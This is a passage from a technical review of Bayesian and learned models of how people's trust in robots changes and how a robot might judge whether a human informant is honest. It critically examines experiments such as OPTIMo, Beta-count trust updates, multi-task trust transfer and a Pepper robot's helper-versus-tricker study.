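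A robot can't determine how high someone's trust is from interventions alone. If every trust value in the recording were 0.1 higher, the changes between windows would be the same, so the transition equation would fit just as well, except near 0 and 1. Adding 15.7 to ω_ib would then offset the higher trust values and leave every predicted intervention in the example unchanged. A person with high trust who is inclined to intervene can therefore behave the same as a person with low trust who is reluctant to.

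Only the ratings distinguish these two people, and Xu had just five from each participant to fit the model. OPTIMo still depends on asking people about their trust, and it mainly adds an estimate of their trust between answers.

### The study behind OPTIMo

Xu tested the model with 21 robotics researchers at Canadian field trials in April 2014. Most were graduate students, and only one was a woman. They had programmed mobile robots for four years on average. Xu chose people with this background because they were likely to have realistic expectations of a robot.

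Each participant supervised a simulated drone as it followed the edges of features in satellite images, including a highway, a forest path and a coastline. The drone steered itself, but the participant could take over by pushing a stick on a gamepad. Every five to ten seconds, the gamepad vibrated to prompt the participant to report whether their trust had changed, and after each session the participant rated their trust. There were ten recorded sessions.

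Xu fitted OPTIMo to each participant's first five sessions, used it to predict the ratings after the last five, and compared it with three older methods. ARMAV is a linear formula based on present and previous performance. ΔT, Xu's earlier regression, predicts the change in trust over each session. AUTC adds up the button presses. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

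| Model | Error | Participants with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, one window per session | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| ARMAV, one formula for everyone | 0.14 | not given |
| ARMAV, fitted to each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| ΔT, one formula for everyone | 0.19 | not given |
| ΔT, fitted to each person | 0.76 | 2 of 21 |
| AUTC | no common scale | 8 of 21 |

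OPTIMo was clearly more accurate than the linear formulas fitted to each person, but the formulas' large errors are unsurprising because several weights had to be estimated from five ratings. ARMAV with one formula for everyone was slightly more accurate than OPTIMo with three-second windows, but it used exact data on whether the drone could see its target, which a real robot would usually lack. An error of 0.16 is still respectable, since Xu assumed that the ratings themselves were uncertain by about 0.1.

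The comparison omits a simpler model that predicts each participant will repeat their average rating from the first five sessions. This model might work well, because Xu found that ratings depended strongly on who gave them.

The correlations are weak evidence for any of the models. With five ratings per participant, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant at the 10% level that Xu used, and about two participants in 21 would reach that level by chance. Adding up button presses did as well as OPTIMo on this measure. OPTIMo used the same button presses when it predicted ratings, so its accuracy doesn't show how much a robot could learn from interventions alone.

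The test sessions also repeated the routes of the first five, and Xu chose σ_t partly by comparing prediction errors on the same dataset. The results therefore show that OPTIMo can track a familiar person's trust on a familiar task, but give little indication of how it would perform on a new task.

### Several robots at once

A person who supervises several robots may trust one much more than another. *A Bayesian Trust Inference Model for Human-Multi-Robot Teams* (Fooladi Mahani, Jiang and Wang, 2021) therefore gives each robot its own hidden trust variable. The network takes the robots' performance in navigation and perception as input, and uses interventions and the person's trust feedback on each robot as evidence. It relates these variables with a categorical Boltzmann machine, which scores combinations of values and converts the scores into probabilities.

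Fooladi Mahani and colleagues fitted the model to each person with a version of expectation maximisation designed for several hidden variables. In a simulated search mission with drones, the model predicted people's interactions with 72.2% accuracy. Whether that is a good result depends on how often people intervened. If they left the drones alone 70% of the time, always predicting no intervention would be 70% accurate.

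*Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, 2020) describes an extension of OPTIMo that allows for correlation between neighbouring robots. If one drone fails, the model can lower its estimate of the person's trust in a similar drone nearby before she reacts. The lower estimate makes sense if she knows that both drones run the same software, but it could be wrong if she thinks that only the first has a fault.

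When a person supervises several robots, it is also harder to interpret why she hasn't intervened. Someone busy steering one drone may leave another alone because she hasn't noticed its mistake. Wang reports a variant that includes the person's workload as well as robot performance and safety. It could in principle give less weight to inaction when she is busy, but Wang demonstrated it only in simulation, as part of a method for assigning tasks.

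### Estimating trust from movement

A robot can infer trust from a person's interventions and commands only if the person has some control over it. Someone working next to a robot arm may have no control over it, but sensors can still record how she moves. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino et al., 2025) tests whether such measurements predict which of two robot motions a person trusts more.

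Fourteen students and research staff each held a beaker while a robot arm poured the contents of another into it. They were told that the chemicals were hazardous, but the robot was pouring coarse salt. Each person completed 16 cycles, in which the arm varied its speed, its distance from the body and its height. From the second cycle on, participants chose whether the latest motion or the best one so far promoted more trust. This gave 15 choices per person and 210 in total.

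The measurements included the participant's reaction time, how far her head moved, whether she faced the task, and how closely her hand matched the robot's speed. Two other measurements described the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. Campagna and colleagues calculated how each measurement differed between the two motions and trained several machine-learning models to predict the choice from these differences. Combining the predictions of three models gave the best accuracy, 84.07%.

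However, most of the data behind this figure was artificial. The researchers generated 630 synthetic samples, giving each the majority label of its five nearest real samples, and then added more to balance the two outcomes. They don't say whether they kept synthetic samples out of the test data. If they didn't, at least about three quarters of the test cases were synthetic, and many were labelled by this nearest-neighbour rule. One of the three combined models uses the same kind of rule, so those labels would be unusually easy for it to predict. The accuracy on real choices alone could be considerably lower.

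The paper also doesn't describe testing the model on people whose data wasn't used to train it. This matters because the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. Across all participants, paying less attention to the task tended to go with preferring the new motion, possibly because people felt confident enough to look away, but for one participant the relationship was reversed. Reaction time was the most influential measurement overall, and both decreases and large increases in it were associated with lower trust in the new motion.

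These results support fitting a separate model to each person, as OPTIMo does. But unlike OPTIMo, Campagna and colleagues' method predicts only which of two motions a person prefers. It doesn't estimate a level of trust or carry evidence over from earlier cycles. A dynamic Bayesian network could do both with the same measurements by treating them as further effects of hidden trust.

### Do interventions reveal trust?

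A person can take over from a robot she trusts, or let one she distrusts carry on. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, an internal state, from reliance, the observable choice to use a machine when some risk is involved. Reliance usually rises with trust, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. Workload, risk and the environment also affect reliance.

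Self-confidence also affects how much a person relies on automation. One of the models in the review calculates a person's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. An experienced pilot and a beginner who trust a drone equally may therefore behave differently, because only the pilot expects to fly better than the drone. OPTIMo has no variable for self-confidence. Its habit weight can account for a constant difference between people, but if a beginner gains confidence and starts to intervene more, OPTIMo's estimate of the beginner's trust is likely to fall even if the trust itself hasn't changed.

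Xu's experiment gave participants reasons besides trust to intervene or hold back. Their score rose much more slowly while they steered, which discouraged interventions, but they lost points if the drone strayed too far. The drone's software also adapted to their corrections, so they could take over to teach it. OPTIMo includes changes of route as an outside reason to steer, but it doesn't represent these motives separately.

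Xu's data also suggest that trust can change without a similar change in how often people intervene. When participants repeated the same routes, their trust ratings changed significantly but their rate of intervention did not. Xu concludes that a model must track trust over time. Alternatively, interventions may have depended partly on the difficulty of the route, which was the same both times.

A later experiment included task difficulty in the model. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) asked 39 students to supervise a simulated robot collecting objects from grocery shelves, and used data from 33. Obstacles made some attempts hard. If nobody interrupted it, the robot succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones. The researchers fitted the model without using any trust ratings, treating trust as a hidden variable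 that is either high or low.

| Attempt | Leaves the robot alone, high trust | Leaves the robot alone, low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hard | 0.94 | 0.43 |

People leave the robot alone on easy attempts whether their trust is high or low, so this behaviour is almost no evidence of trust. Under Bayes' rule, it raises the model's probability of high trust only from an initial 0.82 to about 0.825. On a hard attempt, leaving the robot alone raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.91, and intervening lowers it to 0.32. A robot that ignored difficulty would change its estimate too much after easy attempts and too little after hard ones.

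Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. The 0.43 has a standard error of 0.15. The 1.00 implies that a person who intervenes on an easy attempt certainly has low trust, but participants intervened on only 0.6% of easy attempts, or about seven in the whole experiment. That is too few cases for a robot to draw a certain conclusion.

Mangalindan and colleagues' formula for updating the robot's belief also leaves out what an intervention implies about how much the person trusted the robot beforehand. It only treats the intervention as a bad experience that may reduce trust from then on. After an intervention on a hard attempt, the formula lowers the probability of high trust from 0.82 to 0.57. If the robot first applied Bayes' rule and then allowed for the bad experience, the probability would fall to about 0.30.

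Even if its model includes difficulty, a robot can confuse a person's trust with the effect of the penalty for failure. Participants gained three points if they left the robot alone and it succeeded, lost four if it failed, and got none if they interrupted. To maximize their expected score, they should have interrupted only when they thought the chance of success was below 4/7, or about 57%. If a failure had lost them twelve points, the threshold would have been 80%. Someone who gave the robot a 70% chance of success would therefore leave it alone in the first case and interrupt in the second, despite trusting it equally in both. Probabilities fitted in one workplace may therefore be wrong in another where failures have worse consequences.

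Mangalindan and colleagues checked their hidden variable against participants' answers to a question about trust, on a scale from 0 to 10. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the answers, which is good evidence that the variable is related to trust. But on their fitted curve, this probability rises from 0.46 at an answer of 3 to 0.81 at 5, and then only to 0.88 at 10, so the model distinguishes low trust from moderate trust much better than moderate from high. No participant gave an answer below 3, so the model's estimates for people with very little trust are untested.

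The answers are an imperfect standard. Xu's participants found it hard to rate a robot before they had worked with it, and frequent questions would interrupt the task. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding physiological data, such as brain activity and skin conductance, but note that the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task.

A more direct test of the models would give people extra work, or make the consequences of failure worse, while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. If people intervened more often but rated their trust the same, a good model's estimate of trust should barely change. Neither experiment did this. Xu did not manipulate the drone or the scenes, and in the grocery task the robot also failed more often on the hard attempts.

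## How does trust change after a success or a failure?

A trust model can keep a running count of good and bad experiences, instead of using fixed weights as OPTIMo does, so that each new experience changes trust less as the total grows. The Beta distribution does this with two parameters, one for each count.

### Counting good and bad experiences

A Beta distribution is a curve that shows how probable each level of trust from 0 to 1 is. Its height at trust level t is proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1), where α represents the good experiences so far and β the bad ones. Its mean is α / (α + β). Larger counts make the curve narrower. For example, Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.60, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.05.

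Statisticians often use this curve to estimate an unknown success rate because updating it with Bayes' rule only requires addition. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. People may not weigh successes and failures equally, so Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave each person a separate weight for each. A success adds w^s to α, and a failure adds w^f to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the updated curve. The curve describes the robot's uncertainty about the person's trust, not the person's uncertainty about the robot.

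In an invented case, a person starts at Beta(6, 4) and gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 2.

| Event | α | β | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Success | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Failure | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |

One failure cancels the effect of three successes on the mean, but the curve ends narrower than it started, with its standard deviation down from 0.15 to 0.12. Multiplying both weights and both starting counts by ten would make the curves narrower without changing any mean in the table.

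The rule also works for partial successes. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) grade performance p from 0 to 1, and add w^s × p to α and w^f × (1 − p) to β. At the start of the invented case, a half-success would add 0.5 to α and 1 to β, which lowers mean trust from 0.60 to 0.57. Only a performance above 0.75 would raise this person's mean trust from 0.60.

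### Three regularities

Guo and Yang built the model to fit three patterns from earlier experiments. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) calls them continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation.

Continuity means trust now depends strongly on trust a moment ago. The formula produces this continuity because it adds a single weight to the old counts to get the new ones.

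Negativity bias means that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment from 1992 in which Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic pumps. Trust rose mildly while the pumps worked, then dropped sharply after each of two faults. In the formula, negativity bias comes partly from a failure weight that is larger than the success weight. It also depends on how much the person already trusts the robot. A failure moves the mean further than a success would when

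α / β > w^s (α + β + w^f) / (w^f (α + β + w^s))

With the invented weights and a total count of 10, a failure changes trust more than a success does whenever mean trust is above about 0.35. At Beta(2, 8), where mean trust is 0.2, a success would raise trust by 0.07 and a failure would lower it by only 0.03. With equal weights, a failure still has more effect whenever mean trust is above 0.5, because someone who expects a success learns more from a failure. A larger reaction to failure therefore does not by itself show that a person gives failures extra weight.

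Stabilisation means that trust settles down over repeated interactions with the same machine. The formula produces it through the growing total α + β, by which it divides. At Beta(6, 4) a failure lowers the invented person's trust by 0.10, but at Beta(60, 40) it lowers it by only 0.01. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, mean trust approaches

r w^s / (r w^s + (1 − r) w^f)

With the invented weights, trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.54 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. If a person gives failures extra weight, her trust therefore stays below the robot's true success rate in the long run, however much evidence she sees. The starting counts don't affect this final value, although they can affect her trust for a long time before it gets there.

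When a robot fails for the first time after a long run of successes, negativity bias makes the drop in trust larger and stabilisation makes it smaller. After 25 successes, the invented person's trust would be 0.89, and a failure would lower it by 0.05, half as much as at the start. In Lee and Moray's experiment, the first fault came on trial 26 and still caused a large drop. The formula can reproduce a drop that large only with a much larger failure weight.

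### The test with 39 people

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones. Participants had to steer the drones with a joystick and look for threats in the drones' images, but could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones alerted them to threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

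For each person, Guo and Yang used data from the other 38 to estimate which starting counts and weights are common. They then combined this prior with the person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted the ratings in between. The table shows the average root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 1. ARMAV is the linear formula from Lee and Moray's work that Xu also used as a comparison.

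| Model | Mean error | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| ARMAV | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.080 |

The differences between Guo and Yang's model and the other two are statistically significant, but the comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. To give all three models the same information, Guo and Yang removed interventions from OPTIMo's inputs, although it was designed to use them as evidence. The result is good evidence that a count predicts trust better than a linear update when the robot's performance is the only input, but it doesn't show that performance is a better guide to trust than behaviour.

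The comparison also has no model that repeats the person's latest rating. Such a model could be hard to beat once trust has settled, and the count model benefits from recent ratings. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the initial training from 5 to 40 trials made less difference, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. A robot that uses this model still has to ask people about their trust from time to time.

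The drones were on a screen, so the result may not carry over to a robot that hands someone a tool. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) quotes Krüger and Prilla's complaint that most trust models leave out physical collaboration, and that those that include it ignore the asymmetry of trust.

### People the model fits badly

Guo and Yang clustered the participants into three groups by each person's prediction error and average log trust. They call people in the group with the most good predictions "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the robot's performance and then settles. An "oscillator's" trust keeps swinging widely. A "disbeliever's" trust is constantly low, and four of the 39 participants almost always gave ratings near the bottom of the scale.

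The first label is too strong. Prediction error was one of the two measures used for sorting, so people were placed in that group partly because the model fit them. Most of them may well reason in a roughly Bayesian way, but the clustering isn't independent evidence that they do.

The model can reproduce a disbeliever's low trust but doesn't really explain it. A failure would need 76 times the weight of a success for trust to settle at 0.05 with a drone that is right 80% of the time. A very large starting value of β would also keep trust low, but then the person would hardly respond to the drones. Perhaps these participants had decided beforehand not to rely on automation, or used the rating scale differently from everyone else.

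Oscillators, people whose trust keeps swinging up and down, are a greater problem for the model, because its predicted trust settles as the total of the two counts grows. Multiplying both counts by a number below 1, such as 0.9, before each update could fix this by making old experiences count less. With the invented weights and a robot that succeeds three times out of four, predicted trust would average about 0.60, and a failure would still lower it by about 0.09 after a thousand tasks. But this change would make the predictions worse for people whose trust does settle, so a robot would need to learn a separate rate of forgetting for each person.

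Forgetting would also help when the robot changes. Guo and Yang assume that its ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation of the model. Suppose the invented person has watched 80 successes and 20 failures, which gives Beta(86, 44) and a mean of 0.66. If a faulty software update then made the robot fail every time, her predicted trust would fall to 0.50 only after 21 failures in a row. A real person would probably stop trusting the robot much sooner.

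### Do all failures count alike?

The model gives each person only one failure weight, but people react differently to different failures. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants answered from memory, then received a recommendation from an automated aid and gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials.

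Failures again affected trust more than successes. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and marginally more if she had been right on her own. A correct recommendation raised trust more if she had been wrong on her own. A model that only counts the aid's successes and failures would miss these differences. Its weights for successes and failures would have to depend on how the task ended and on what the person could have done without help, which a Bayesian network could represent with two more nodes.

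The kind of failure matters too. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people watched online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. The first video showed a success, one of five kinds of failure, or a failure followed by a success, and the next two showed successes. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss, which measures reliance more directly than a rating does. Different failures affected the robot's perceived reliability differently, and later successes restored it without any apology or explanation from the robot. The count model predicts this recovery through success alone, but giving every failure the same weight would overestimate the damage from some failures and underestimate it from others.

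In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the effect of a failure on trust depends on how the robot responds. The model treats trust as either high or low. High trust always stays high after a successful delivery. After a failure, it stays high with probability 0.83 if the robot gives a short explanation, or 0.67 if it apologises and promises to do better. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so trust does not become more stable as successes accumulate. The chance that trust stays high through five failures with short explanations is 0.83⁵, or about 0.39, however many successes come in between.

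Trust scores from *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) provide a rough check on both negativity bias and stabilisation. Mean trust began at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered some material and showed a happy face, and fell to 57.0 after a failure, a drop nearly twice as large as the rise. But if the scores are treated as percentages, the count model can reproduce them with a failure weight only about 6% above the success weight, because trust was already high when the failure happened.

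The robot then apologised, and trust recovered to 65.6. In a second task, trust reached 74.2 after a success and dropped to 54.1 after another failure. With the same weights, the count model predicts a drop of about 13 points because the counts have grown, but the actual drop was 20.1. These figures are group averages, and the model has no term for an apology or a happy face. Still, trust did not stabilise as the formula implies. One possible reason is that experience from the first task may have counted for less in the second.

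### From one task to another

A person who has watched a robot carry boxes safely may not trust it to carry a glass of water. Soh, Xie and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how much experience with a robot on one task changes people's trust in it on another. They ran the same experiment in two settings, with 32 people in total. In one, a Fetch research robot picked up household objects or moved around a mock apartment. In the other, a self-driving car in virtual reality parked or dealt with traffic.

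Participants watched the robot attempt two tasks of the same category and difficulty, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. Before and after watching, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot to do three other tasks. Afterwards, trust in another household task of the same category differed from trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points on average. For tasks of a different category, the difference was 1.78 points. Some trust or distrust still carried over between categories.

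After successes, trust also transferred more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving simulator, participants' trust after successes differed by 1.25 points between the task they had seen and an easier one, and by 2.43 points between that task and a harder one. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for household tasks, but the averages in their text show the opposite and look swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

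A single number for trust can't represent these differences. Soh and colleagues therefore treat trust as a function that gives a value for each task, and compare three ways of updating it:

- **Bayesian:** a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, gives each task a hidden score that a formula converts into trust. Seeing the robot perform one task changes the scores of others in proportion to their similarity. In an invented example, if watching the robot pick up a bottle raises the score for bottles by 1, a similarity of 0.8 raises the score for cans by 0.8, and a similarity of 0.1 raises the score for crossing a room by 0.1.
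- **Neural:** a recurrent neural network reads the outcomes one at a time and condenses them into a list of numbers, which it combines with a description of the new task. It doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule.
- **Hybrid:** the Gaussian process makes its Bayesian update, and a small neural network adds a correction.

A robot's success reassures people more about easier tasks than about harder ones. Similarity between tasks can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues addressed this by giving the Bayesian model imaginary earlier experiences, which represent what an average person expects of the robot before seeing it.

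They compared the three models with a linear update similar to OPTIMo's, which has one trust value for all tasks, and with a constant-trust model. The table shows the mean absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people and for tasks that were not in the training data.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
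| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Linear | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

An error of 0.16 is about one point on the seven-point scale. As expected, the three models that allow for transfer have the clearest advantage over the linear one on new tasks. Soh and colleagues conclude from the hybrid's results that trust is not purely Bayesian, but the evidence is mixed. Most of these averages have a standard error of about 0.01, so the hybrid is clearly better than the Bayesian model on new driving tasks but practically equal to it for new people in the household setting. Removing the Bayesian part of the hybrid's update made its predictions worse.

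Each participant also saw only two demonstrations, both with the same outcome, so the data can't show how trust transfers after a mix of successes and failures, which is what most people would have seen after a week with a real robot.

The models estimate how similar tasks are from the words in their descriptions, which can produce badly wrong predictions. After a robot had moved around obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon, the model gave sensible predictions of 0.86 for trust in going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana. But it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon". The words resemble those of an ordinary navigation task, and the model does not represent what is physically possible.

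### Trust in teams

People can also gain or lose trust in a robot they have never worked with when a colleague tells them about it. *TIP* (Trust Inference and Propagation; Guo, Yang and Shi, 2024) extends the count model to teams of several people and robots. It distinguishes between direct experience, gained by working with a robot, and indirect experience, gained through other team members.

Indirect experience could enter the counts through a simple rule. Suppose Ana's trust in a drone is Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.60, and Ben tells her that his trust in it is 0.90, a gap of 0.30. If Ana trusts Ben's judgement at 0.8 and gives reports a weight of 5, his report adds 5 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 1.2 to α, and her trust rises to 0.64. If Ben had said 0.30 instead, the same amount would go to β, and her trust would fall to 0.54.

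Such a rule can count the same evidence more than once. If Ben repeats his opinion every hour, Ana's counts keep growing although he has seen nothing new. If his opinion came from her, both can become more and more certain based on a single flight. To avoid this, the robot would have to track where each opinion came from.

Guo and colleagues tested TIP with 15 pairs of people, who each carried out a search and detection task with two drones. TIP predicted trust significantly better than a baseline model. The experiment had only 30 participants in teams of two, so it provides little evidence about larger groups, where an opinion can reach someone by several routes.

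*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested whether people are influenced more by a friend than by a stranger. Its 64 participants worked in pairs over 15 sessions with two drones of differing reliability, and rated both the drones they had used and those they knew only indirectly. Trust spread between teammates in both kinds of pair, and the amount that spread did not differ significantly, even though friends trusted each other much more than strangers did. This result counts against the rule for Ana and Ben, in which more trust in a teammate always gives that teammate's report more influence. However, with only 32 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People may also trust a friend more as a person without thinking that she is a better judge of drones.

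## How does a robot judge how far to trust a person?

A robot that acts on what people tell it also needs to estimate how far to trust them. In *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, Patacchiola (2018) studied how a robot can tell reliable informants from unreliable ones. In 2016, he and Angelo Cangelosi published a Bayesian network for this problem, which they tested on a simulated version of an experiment with preschool children.

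### Helpers and trickers

Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman published the original experiment in 2011, and Vinanzi and colleagues summarise it in their 2019 paper on a humanoid robot. It involved 90 children, split equally between three-, four- and five-year-olds. Each child watched a video of an adult looking for a sticker in one of two boxes while another adult gave advice. The adviser was either a helper, who always pointed to the right box, or a tricker, who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then pointed to a box for the child, who could follow the advice or ignore it. The children also answered questions about what the adviser was thinking.

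Only the five-year-olds treated helpers and trickers differently. Vanderbilt and her colleagues concluded that these children had a mature theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people's beliefs and intentions can differ from one's own. A younger child may see that the advice was wrong without realising that the tricker knew where the sticker was.

### Beliefs and actions in four nodes

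Patacchiola and Cangelosi's network has four variables. Each has two possible values, a and b, for the two places where the sticker can be.

- X_I is the informant's belief about where the sticker is, which the robot can't observe.
- Y_I is the informant's action, pointing to a or b.
- X_R is the robot's own belief about where the sticker is.
- Y_R is the robot's action, searching at a or b.

An arrow runs from X_I to Y_I because an informant's belief affects where she points. Arrows also run from X_R and Y_I to Y_R because the robot acts on both its own belief and her advice.

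Suppose an informant points to location a, but the sticker is at location b. She lied if she believed it was at b, and made an honest mistake if she believed it was at a. The network estimates her belief from where she pointed and from a table of how her pointing has matched her beliefs in the past. If she has a helper's record, she probably believes what she indicates, so wrong advice looks like a mistake, whereas the same advice from someone with a tricker's record looks like a lie.

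To fill in that table, the robot needs a record of the informant's beliefs, which it never observed. Vinanzi and colleagues' robot assigns them by a rule that differs between its "mature" and "immature" versions. When advice turns out to be wrong, the mature version records that the informant believed the opposite of what she indicated, so it treats all wrong advice as lies. The immature version records that she believed what she indicated, so it treats even lies as honest mistakes.

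The mature rule is reasonable in the sticker game, because the informant places the sticker herself and knows where it is. But a forgetful colleague who gave wrong directions six times in good faith would get the same table as a tricker.

A robot can better distinguish a dishonest informant from an uninformed one if it has evidence of what the person knew. In an invented example, 5% of informants are dishonest and 90% know where an object is. Among those who know, honest informants point to the wrong place 1% of the time and dishonest ones always do. Informants who don't know guess, and are wrong half the time. After one wrong answer, the probability that the informant is dishonest is about 0.46. That probability rises to 0.84 if the robot saw her put the object down, but stays at 0.05 if the robot knows she was out of the room. Patacchiola and Cangelosi's network would need another node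 to represent whether the informant is well informed.

### A robot with one network per person

Vinanzi and colleagues built the network into SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper. People took turns sitting opposite the robot at a table with two marked positions. The robot learned to recognise each person's face and kept a separate network for each person, with the same nodes and arrows but different probability tables. For a stranger, it generated a network from its memories of other people.

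In the first phase, the informant put the sticker on one of two positions and told the robot where to look. The robot always followed this advice, checked with its camera whether the sticker was there, and stored the sticker's position and the advice as an episode. It collected six episodes per person, three with the sticker at each position. This differs slightly from the original experiment, where the children only watched the informant help or mislead someone else.

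The robot then filled in its tables by maximum likelihood, which sets each probability to the share of episodes in which the event happened. For example, if an informant pointed to a in N_a episodes and to b in N_b, the estimated probability of pointing to a is N_a / (N_a + N_b). For a node with parents, the robot calculated a separate share for each combination of the parents' values.

The robot uses Pearl's message-passing algorithm to draw conclusions from the tables. Each node sends its neighbours a pair of numbers that summarises the evidence on its side of the graph, and the neighbours combine the pair with their own tables. The result is exact because at most one path connects any two nodes in this graph.

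Vinanzi and colleagues tested two kinds of inference. To decide where to search, the robot enters the informant's advice as evidence and picks the more probable position for Y_R. To answer its version of the questions the children were asked, it looks at the sticker, enters its own belief and action, and infers what the informant believes and where she would point. The table gives the results for a sticker or a suggestion at position a.

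| Probability | Helper, either version | Tricker, mature version | Tricker, immature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| After advice to look at a: informant believes a | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After advice to look at a: robot searches at a | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Robot sees the sticker at a: informant believes a | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Robot sees the sticker at a: informant would point to a | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

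Like the five-year-olds, the mature robot followed the helper's advice but searched the other position after the tricker's. The immature robot followed both. The mature robot also estimated that the tricker probably knew where the sticker was (0.57) but would point to the wrong place (0.62). Vinanzi and colleagues reverse the first result in their text, but the figures in their table make sense, since a tricker has to know the right position to avoid it reliably.

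### Does the robot need a theory of mind?

The robot matches the children because of the rule for recording episodes. The immature robot has the same figures for the helper and the tricker, so it cannot use its memory to learn the difference between them.

The informant's belief also has no effect on where the robot searches. Once the robot knows where she pointed, the probabilities for Y_R depend only on that advice and on X_R. A robot that misjudged only the tricker's belief would still learn that the sticker is never where the tricker points, and would search the other position. The immature robot's published figures can be reproduced only if it also records the sticker as having been where the tricker pointed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a theory of mind helps a robot decide whose advice to follow, because a simple record of right and wrong advice would work as well.

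The robot's behavior is also weak evidence about children. The researchers chose which version of the rule to run, so the robot didn't develop from one to the other. The rule is also only one possible explanation of why younger children follow a tricker. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes two experiments in which three-year-olds kept following an adult's misleading pointing or speech, but learned faster to ignore a misleading marker or arrow. A child using the immature rule would misread all of these signals equally. The difference suggests that young children find it especially hard to discount pointing and speech, although they may also have kept trusting the adult and decided that they had misunderstood the marker.

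The age pattern may not hold everywhere either. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, a study of children from the Hai||om people of northern Namibia, found no increase in mistrust with age. The children mistrusted their partner in almost a third of trials even when both would gain from cooperating. However, they played a different game, and with children they knew well, so past experience with each other may have affected their choices. A stronger test of the robot's model would compare its predictions with each child's choices from trial to trial. *Trusting Wisely?* combines experiments and computational methods in this way to examine how young children adjust to trustworthy and untrustworthy partners.

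### Outcomes the robot has never seen

Six episodes are too few to fill every entry in the tables. If a helper has always told the truth, maximum likelihood gives zero probability that she will point away from where she believes the sticker is. The robot would then be certain that any wrong advice from her was an honest mistake.

A second gap would prevent the robot from making any decision. Until it finds the sticker, it must average over both possible positions. If the helper points to a, the robot therefore needs to know what to do if the sticker is at a and what to do if it is at b. The helper never pointed to a while the sticker was at b in the six episodes, so the share for that combination is 0/0, which is undefined.

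The published figures show that the robot avoided both problems. Pure maximum likelihood would put the probability that the helper believes what she indicates at 1.00, but the table gives 0.80. Adding one imaginary episode for each possible outcome, a common correction called Laplace smoothing, removes the difference. Three truthful episodes at a position then give (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80, and a combination that never occurred gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.50. The probability of following the helper is the average of these two, 0.65, as in the table. The same correction reproduces all the other figures. Vinanzi and colleagues mention only maximum likelihood, so their software may have applied the correction automatically.

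Smoothing keeps the robot from being certain after a few episodes, but in this network it also permanently limits trust. As truthful episodes accumulate, the 0.80 approaches 1, while the 0.50 stays the same because a perfect helper never points to a when the sticker is at b. The average therefore can't rise above 0.75.

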